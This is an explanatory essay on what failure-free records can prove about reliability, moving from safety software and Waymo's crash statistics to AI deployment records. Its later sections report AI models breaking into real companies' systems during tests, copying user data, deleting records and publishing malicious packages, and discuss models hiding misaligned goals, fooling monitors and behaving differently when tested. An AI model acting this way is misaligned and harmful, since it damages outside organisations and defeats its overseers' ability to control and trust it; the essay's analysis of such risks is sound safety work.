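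One argument is that careful development leaves few faults, so carefully made software should be safe. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. Suppose a development method has produced ten programs that all met the requirement. With a uniform prior, Laplace's formula gives an 11/12 chance, or 92%, that the eleventh will meet it too. Even that is generous, because it assumes somebody knows that the first ten met the requirement.

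Service experience can supply the missing evidence later, but slowly. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew its 100 million hours without a failure of the system, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 100 million per hour, still 30 times the requirement. A good record can also end suddenly. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

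Another solution is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the software has to act). A reactor that needs more protection than that must have a separate safety system. Demonstrating 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is a lot but possible.

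### Why testing alone falls short

In a paper whose journal version appeared in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. They assumed a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion, so its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
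| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies on test.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system through 130 failures. After selected ones, they used a reliability growth model to estimate the average time to the next failure.

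| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated average time to next failure | Test time divided by that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, the test time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to failure grew less than fourfold. In Duane's formula, that corresponds to a β of about 0.53, within the usual range for hardware. As with hardware, the explanation is that the common faults turn up first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

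Butler and Finelli tried extending such a trend to the billion-hour level. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after five corrections. If the improvement continued at the same pace, and the program handled one input a minute, programmers would have to remove about 17 faults. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than real use. For five other programs, it would take 19 to 66 years. Real control systems handle far more inputs per hour, so finding the last fault would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

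A third approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance of failure could be as high as about 1% per hour. Testing for independence would require showing that joint failures are rarer than one in a billion, which is the same kind of testing problem that using three versions was meant to avoid. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed, several versions were more reliable than one, but by much less than independence would predict, because different teams tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

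### Even odds of an equally long run

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a perfect test result would prove. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), the continuous counterpart of (1 − p)^n. To represent an observer who knows nothing, they used a prior that gives every value of λ equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, multiplying this flat curve by e^(−λt₀) and rescaling it gives a curve with the height

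t₀ × e^(−λt₀)

The chance of a further t hours without a failure is the average of e^(−λt) over that curve:

∫ t₀ × e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and an observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion was even. A uniform prior gives almost the same result for rockets. After the Shuttle's first 24 successes, the chance of another 24 in a row would have been 25/49, or 51%.

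The result depends on the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini admitted that theirs was rather unrealistic. The equivalent of Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to very low failure rates, raises the chance from 50% to 71%. But no modest change of prior makes 1,000 hours of testing evidence about a billion hours.

A strong prior can do so, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. In their example, the requirement is an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the program has passed a 1,000-hour test. One prior that leads to the conclusion that the program meets this requirement already gives it a 46% chance before the test, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

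### Reasoning from the worst defensible prior

If the prior matters this much, an assessor should not have to invent parts of it without evidence. In 2011 Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

An example with safety software that acts only on demand appears in Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The requirement is that p, the chance of failing on a demand, is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor can defend one belief, a 75% chance that p is 1 in 100,000 or less. The worst prior puts that 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, which is as bad as the belief allows. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable program is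 hardest to expose. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the program meets the requirement is

0.75 × 0.99999^n / (0.75 × 0.99999^n + 0.25 × 0.9999^n)

The assessor's one belief reduces the number of tests needed to reach 95% from about 30,000, using the ordinary confidence bound, to about 20,500.

Caution can also make the test longer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found a general solution for the worst-case chance that software handles a given number of future demands. In one comparison, the software must have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. Showing this takes 4,602 successes in a row with a full uniform prior, but 46,861 if the assessor keeps only the probabilities that prior gives to three broad ranges of p. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the prior's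 uniform shape within each range, which few assessors could justify.

They also discuss what to do after a failure. It is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the record and start again, though testers may think starting again is the cautious choice. With the uniform prior, the software needs 9,229 demands in total if one of them fails and the failure stays in the count. Starting again would require at most 9,204 in total, even if the failure came on the last test.

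### The possibility that a program has no faults

A simple program might contain no faults at all, in which case p is exactly zero. Some confidence in this possibility changes the prediction a great deal. Let q be the prior chance that the program is fault-free, and suppose the assessor can say nothing about how bad it is otherwise. If u is the chance that a faulty version would have survived the run so far, the chance of an equally long run to come is

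(q + (1 − q) × u²) / (q + (1 − q) × u)

When q is 50%, the least favourable value of u is 0.41, which gives a chance of 83%. In the worst case, a q of 90% gives 97%, a q of 10% gives 48%, close to the 50% from Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior, and a q of zero gives zero. These results hold for a run of any length. However far ahead the assessor looks, the chance of no failure never drops below q, whereas for a program with any fault that real inputs can trigger, it eventually falls towards zero.

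Justifying q is difficult. A formal proof can help, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that it applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A single failure can also remove the benefit, because it proves that the program has a fault. If the assessor has stated no other belief, the worst-case prediction then falls to zero.

### When tests are correlated

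All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt that assumption. Its model has two unknowns, p and the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. If that chance equals p, the tests are independent. If it is 100%, every test in a run has the same result as the first, so 100,000 successes provide no more information than one.

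The table gives the worst-case confidence that the on-demand software meets the requirement of 1 in 10,000, again assuming the 75% belief. In the last two columns, the assessor allows a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, meaning that failures tend to cluster. In the last column, the 75% belief is that the software has no faults.

| Tests without a failure | Independent tests | 5% chance of correlation | 5% chance of correlation, 75% belief in no faults |
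|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |

With the 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls towards zero with further successes. This is because the worst prior gives the good program a failure probability of exactly 1 in 100,000. Such a program would probably have failed at least once in 300,000 independent tests, whereas a bad program whose tests all have the same result would almost certainly have passed them all. Some prior belief that the program is fault-free stops the fall, since a fault-free program would also pass every test. But confidence then levels off at 94%, because more tests can't distinguish a fault-free program from a bad one whose tests all have the same result.

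Someone who sees 300,000 successes will still reasonably suspect that p is far below 1 in 100,000, so success isn't bad news. The worst prior excludes that possibility only because the assessor never claimed it. In practice, assessors should check whether the tests could have revealed a failure, because the tests may have been too easy or the checking program may have missed wrong answers. According to Salako and Zhao, an isolated failure can even help, because it is evidence that failures don't cluster. After such a failure, confidence can eventually grow towards 100%.

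### Failures recorded without their type

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that checks each movement a self-driving car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can intervene when there is no danger or fail to intervene when there is. A coarse log gives only the combined number of these errors.

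The missing detail makes no difference if there are no errors, but it can matter enormously after one. In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a certain error rate, and then makes one mistake. An assessor who knows the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain that confidence. An assessor who knows only that a mistake occurred seems to need about a thousandth as many, although both use the worst prior that fits their beliefs.

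The first assessor has to consider that a good monitor might almost never make that kind of mistake, so seeing one is strong evidence of a bad monitor. The second assessor's calculation uses only the total, so it cannot include that possibility. The worst prior is therefore cautious only for the data used in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the detailed calculation for every possible split between the two types and using the lowest result. The decision counts are hypothetical, but the problem applies to any log that mixes different types of failure.

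### RAND's 275 million miles

Salako and Zhao think nobody can expect driving software to be fault-free, because it relies on machine learning to do a complicated job. Its assessors therefore can't rely on a belief that the software has no faults, which is the belief that helps most with simple software. However, they can draw on the very long driving record that cars can accumulate.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, asked how many miles self-driving cars would need. They used the American death rate for 2013, Salako and Zhao note, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial and a death is a failure, the rule of three gives

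3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

Cars that drove this far without a death would demonstrate, at 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. With one death, they would need to drive about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million.

In 2016 this was an argument that road testing could not demonstrate the cars' reliability before they went on sale. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million required. Most of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. By March it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months.

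### Waymo's crash record

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare crash rates much sooner than death rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles. Its human benchmarks come from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. The largest reduction, 96% according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The table compares this study with others.

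| Comparison | Miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash records, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% |
| Crash types, 2025 | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026 | About 50 million | All crashes studied | 68% |
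| Waymo's own update, September 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with an injury | 82% |

The last row comes from Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), which quotes Waymo as counting 841 fewer injury-causing crashes. That implies its cars had about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. If the human benchmark is exactly right, chance variation in a count of 185 gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction. With this much data, uncertainty in the benchmark matters more than chance variation.

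Critics have focused on the benchmark. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The study under discussion, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The Waymo rate is based on only about 64 crashes, so with sampling error alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

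The IIHS results also varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog (2026) noted that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable to the police. Waymo said that the study confirmed the company's earlier peer-reviewed analyses.

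Two other kinds of evidence avoid some of these problems. Insurance claims don't depend on whether the police wrote a report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the claims study, which found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than even recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems. This comparison addresses the complaint that the average human driver in an average car is too easy to beat. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it cannot show how often driverless cars crash, but the mix agrees with the 2025 finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell especially far.

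The 80% reduction in injuries would disappear only if the benchmark overstated human drivers' injury crashes about fivefold. The San Francisco figure for all crashes is much less certain.

### What the record shows about deaths

At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would therefore fall just short of demonstrating, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its record could include a death caused by a speeding driver who hit one of its cars. RAND's rate is national and includes rural highways, so it is a rough benchmark for a city taxi service.

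The figures Waymo publicises combine deaths with serious injuries. EVwire reported that through March 2026 Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer over 220 million miles. That implies about three such crashes instead of 48. The 95% upper bound for a count of three is 7.8, so the reduction is at least 84% if the human benchmark is right. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure from the company's September update.

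Many fatal crashes begin like the ones that cause serious injuries, so this is good evidence that deaths are rarer too. It is weaker evidence of how much rarer, because some dangers might kill people without first causing many injuries. Showing from deaths alone that Waymo's death rate is 80% lower would take nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death, or more than six years at 4 million miles a week.

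### What happens when the software changes

Those miles would also come from many versions of the software. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant updates or changes in where and how the cars drive. An assessor who wants to use the record from before an update has to defend a belief about that update.

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version meets a safety target and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts add up, so the assessor can be only 85% sure that the new version meets the target. More elaborate forms of conservative Bayesian inference combine this starting belief with the miles the new version has driven.

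Those miles quickly provide enough data on common outcomes. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in 4 million miles, while Waymo's own average implies about three. If an update made its cars as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of seeing five or fewer in the first week would be about 0.3%. Demonstrating that a new version is at least as safe as human drivers takes three to four weeks without a serious-injury crash, or 16 months without a fatal one. A company that makes significant updates more often than every 16 months can therefore never demonstrate this for deaths with any single version.

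A company can limit the danger by releasing an update to a few cars first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed in 2022 adding cars only as safe operation justifies more confidence in the next stage. The early cars could still have an accident, but a bad update would have fewer miles in which to cause one.

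## What can the deployment record of an AI model show about its safety?

AI developers often replace their models within months, but the models build up a record much faster than any fleet of cars. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, writes a reply to whatever a user types. Newer ones can also browse the web, run programs and work alone for hours. People send language models billions of requests a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). Even at one billion a day, language models receive more requests each second than there have ever been orbital launch attempts.

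A model's deployment record is what people have observed of its behaviour in real use. A natural argument for a model's safety is that it has answered billions of requests and nothing terrible has happened. Developers and outside reviewers have made more careful versions of this argument.

### The argument from wide use

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers whether Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, might sabotage the organisations that use it. The main worry is a model with misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that people had used its earlier models so widely, sometimes in high-stakes work, that a model "coherently pursuing misaligned goals" would probably have given warning signs, and the company had seen none. It infers that its training methods tend to produce models without such goals, and that Opus 4.6 is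 very unlikely to have them because it closely resembles its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 directly and argued that the model was not capable enough to hide bad goals from those tests. Based on all of this, it rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with that rating. But METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents". METR (2025) had also used experience with previous models to review an earlier Anthropic report. That report, Anthropic (2025), left out most of the evidence from after the model's release so that the same analysis could apply to later models.

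Anthropic says the argument cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe, because it depends on experience with a similar model that is not much less capable. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* gave the argument less weight for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than those between previous releases.

### What a clean record rules out

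Suppose a model has had a billion conversations and nobody has seen it cause a certain kind of harm. If it caused that harm once in a million conversations, there should have been about 1,000 cases. Even if people noticed only one case in a hundred, they should have seen about ten, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. So even if most failures go unnoticed, a clean record of this size is very strong evidence against any theory that predicts frequent harm, such as the theory that the model hurts its users whenever it can.

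If a model has a billion conversations without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure probability at 3 in a billion per conversation. No rocket could fly often enough to demonstrate a bound close to that, but a model also has far more opportunities to fail. At a trillion conversations a year, a failure probability at that bound would mean 3,000 failures a year, or about eight a day, and the record cannot rule this out even if the true number is zero.

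Three thousand failures a year would be a very good result if the failures were rude replies, but a terrible one if they were help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a trillion conversations would take three trillion conversations without a failure.

The flat prior that software researchers used for long test runs gives a similar result. After a billion clean conversations, the chance that the next trillion will all be clean is only about 1 in 1,000.

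### What counts as a trial?

A customer deciding whether to keep using an old model can count each conversation with it as a trial, but a developer deciding whether to release a new one wants to know how often new models turn out to be dangerous. For that purpose, each release is one trial, however many conversations follow it.

The table shows how the same hypothetical record, with no failures, looks when the observer counts it in different ways.

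| What counts as one trial | Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | 1 billion | 3 in a billion |
| A long task that the model does alone | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| A new model | 20 | 14% |
| A large jump in capability | 3 | 63% |

The 14% is an upper bound, not an estimate, as it was for a rocket with 20 flights and no failures. A developer can also reasonably object that its releases are not 20 unrelated experiments. If the next model is trained almost the same way as the last, it will probably behave similarly, so the billion conversations with the last model are good evidence about it.

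This is why Anthropic relied so heavily on the resemblance between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The weeks of public use that METR cited, by contrast, were of Opus 4.6 itself. This evidence doesn't depend on the two models being alike, but it is available only after release.

### Is the record clean?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes a fourth. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The models had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

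| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
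| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |

Other developers had similar cases. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* recounts how an OpenAI test agent escaped from its closed environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August 2026, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta had confirmed an incident, and in September The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reported one at Google. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

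Whether these incidents count against the record depends on which kind of failure the record tracks. The developers meant to isolate the tests from the outside world and failed. McKerchar sees the OpenAI case mainly as a failure of containment. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own cases, and TechSpot quotes it as calling them a "failure of operational security". The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic initially took those statements at face value.

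By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' conduct was also at fault. It reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

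The incidents are better described as near misses for the products that the public uses. The models lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. That is encouraging, but three successes out of three demonstrate a reliability of only 37% at 95% confidence.

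The four incidents were also near misses if the failure being counted is a catastrophe, though they were failures for the companies whose systems the models entered. A count of catastrophes would leave out all four, much as a count of lost Shuttles left out the flights with eroded seals.

One of the incidents could also easily have been worse. The internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic reran that part of the incident, the model continued the attack in most of the runs.

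The incidents do not refute the February report's claim, which was about models that coherently pursue misaligned goals. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. The report had also allowed for rare misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations. Still, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In a later document on its 5.1 models, Anthropic attributes the change to increased uncertainty.

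### How often did it happen?

The first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, which brought the total to seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is lower by a factor of nearly 3,000, although both are based on almost the same events.

Anthropic also simulated the situation that Mythos 5 had faced, and the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs. So the failure was extremely rare among all transcripts but very common in the situation that led to it. Forecasting next year's failures requires knowing how often that situation will come up, and the deployment record cannot show this if people start using the models in new ways.

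### Failures that nobody noticed

The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic therefore did not know about it when it published its February report on the same model, and neither did METR when it cited the absence of major incidents in public use. METR's statement was still correct, because the incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in a private test. But a record can appear free of incidents for months only because nobody has searched the relevant files.

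When people notice only a fraction d of failures, a record of n apparently clean conversations bounds the failure probability at about

3/(n × d)

If observers notice only one failure in a thousand, a billion conversations with no noticed failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million, which allows three million failures in a trillion conversations. The fraction noticed is close to 1 for events like a large attack, but it could be very small for subtle errors that a model deliberately leaves in a program. The deployment record is therefore much better evidence about conspicuous harm than about sabotage.

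Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents it had missed. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding four out of four demonstrates, at 95% confidence, that such a search catches at least 47% of incidents. Even that figure is generous, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

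Automatic monitors can also make the same mistake as the model they are watching. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the systems as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A company that can overlook this for eleven months can presumably miss some harmful replies too.

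A model that hides its goals is a harder problem, because it would produce the same clean record as a safe model. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is safe, a 9% chance that it is openly harmful, and a 1% chance that it is harmful but will behave well until it has a good opportunity. A long clean record nearly rules out the openly harmful model, but slightly raises the chance of the hidden one, from 1% to 1.1%.

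Anthropic accepts that the deployment record would not be sufficient evidence in this case. But it argues that a model is very unlikely to become this careful without less careful models first failing and revealing the strategy. It also argued in April that Opus 4.6 and earlier models could not have hidden such goals reliably across so many uses. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the models being weak, so it will give less assurance about each new generation.

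### Many copies of one model

Every copy of a model uses the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A fault in the weights is therefore in every copy, whereas a rocket factory can make one bad engine among a hundred good ones. Any copy of the model is likely to fail in a situation that triggers the fault. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model attacked the same company in four separate runs of the same exercise.

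This weakens the evidence from the billion conversations, much as correlated tests do for safety software. Suppose again that harm occurs once in a million conversations on average, but in bursts of 1,000, for example when a popular product puts the model in a situation it handles badly. A billion conversations would contain one burst on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. If the failures were independent, the chance of a clean record would be practically zero. The 95% bound rises from 3 in a billion to about 3 in a million, because the observer can rule out only rates above three bursts per billion conversations.

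Sharing weights also has an advantage, because copies have no manufacturing differences. A test of one copy is a test of them all, and a correction can reach every user at once. But the correction may be only partial. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs instead of 80%. If five copies of a model with a 30% rate faced that situation, the chance that at least one did harm would still be 83%. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to real systems.

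### Does an old model's record predict the next one's?

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when the company deployed four models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers took real conversations with an old model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. An automatic grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.

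A very simple alternative to the simulation is to assume that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, but on average they were no better. This supports the argument from earlier models, at least for behaviour common enough to be counted, because the previous model's record was about as good a guide as a much more elaborate method.

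The old record was less useful when behaviour changed. Eleven of the 20 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted eight of those more accurately than the old rates did. A record also cannot show how often the next model will misbehave in a new way. GPT-5.1 introduced a misbehaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search for information. An automated review of the simulated conversations would have found this before release.

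Even the simulation greatly underestimated one rate. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think this happened mainly because their simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely enough.

### More autonomy and access

The conditions in which a model is used can change even if its weights stay the same. Mythos Preview worked more autonomously than any earlier Anthropic model, and Anthropic notes that developers in general are giving models more tools and more permission to act without asking. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Even a billion short chats provide little evidence about how a model will behave thirty hours into a task it cannot complete.

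The best response is to release a model gradually, as with driverless cars, so that the record grows along with the danger. Anthropic used Mythos Preview within the company first and then offered it to a small group of customers. Suppose a new ability causes harm in one task out of 100,000. A trial of 300,000 tasks would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem and would cause about three harmful events. Going straight to 30 million tasks would cause about 300.

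Gradual release works only if the early failures are small enough to accept and people notice them before the next stage. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and released several more capable models in that time. A cautious schedule would have helped little if the developer had been expanding access based on a record that left out the most important incident.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

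Models often recognise tests, and they may behave better when they do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to say whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend, between 62% and 76% of the records contained reasoning about who might be checking the work, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

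The deployment record is valuable because its requests come from real users, so a model that behaves well there is probably not doing so just because it thinks it is being tested. Simulated deployment keeps most of this advantage, since GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests.

The 2026 incidents show the opposite problem, in which models mistook the real world for a test. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while it was harming real companies. When such a model recognises a test as fake, its behaviour may look worse than it would be in reality, or it may show what the model would do if it mistook a real situation for a test. Anthropic could not tell which. In its later simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated.

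### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer wants to know about rare failures before the model has had a billion conversations. One approach is to ask the same question many times, since a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer differently each time.

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, all with safety training. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most cautious of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A single safe answer, like a single successful flight, is only one successful trial and shows little about reliability.

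In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these small probabilities to predict failures in a larger deployment. They first estimated the chance that the model would respond badly to each request in a test set. Then they looked at how the highest of these chances grew as the set became larger. If P is the highest chance among n requests, they found that −log P tends to shrink by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

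Suppose the worst request among 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a bad response, and the worst among 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. These probabilities are 10^-6 and 10^-4, so the size of the exponent falls by one third, from 6 to 4. The forecasts in the last two rows assume that it falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance of a bad response to the worst request |
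|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failure and might call the model safe. But according to the forecast, 100,000 requests would probably include one that causes a failure about once in every 60 attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten most dangerous requests in the test set.

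The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When it used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of set sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. It also predicted fairly well when a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, though only in multiple-choice questions.

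A forecast that is off by a factor of ten has a large error by engineering standards, but it is useful when the alternative is guessing from a test with no failures. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. Their largest forecasts covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a trillion real requests is a billion times the size of a 1,000-request test.

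Angell and colleagues used a method called importance sampling to estimate each small probability from fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version and corrected for the difference. Suppose 50 out of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is only a thousandth as likely to produce each of them. The original's estimated failure probability is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would produce an average of one failure per 10,000 answers. In their experiments, importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

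They also found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a clean record for one wording is poor evidence about another.

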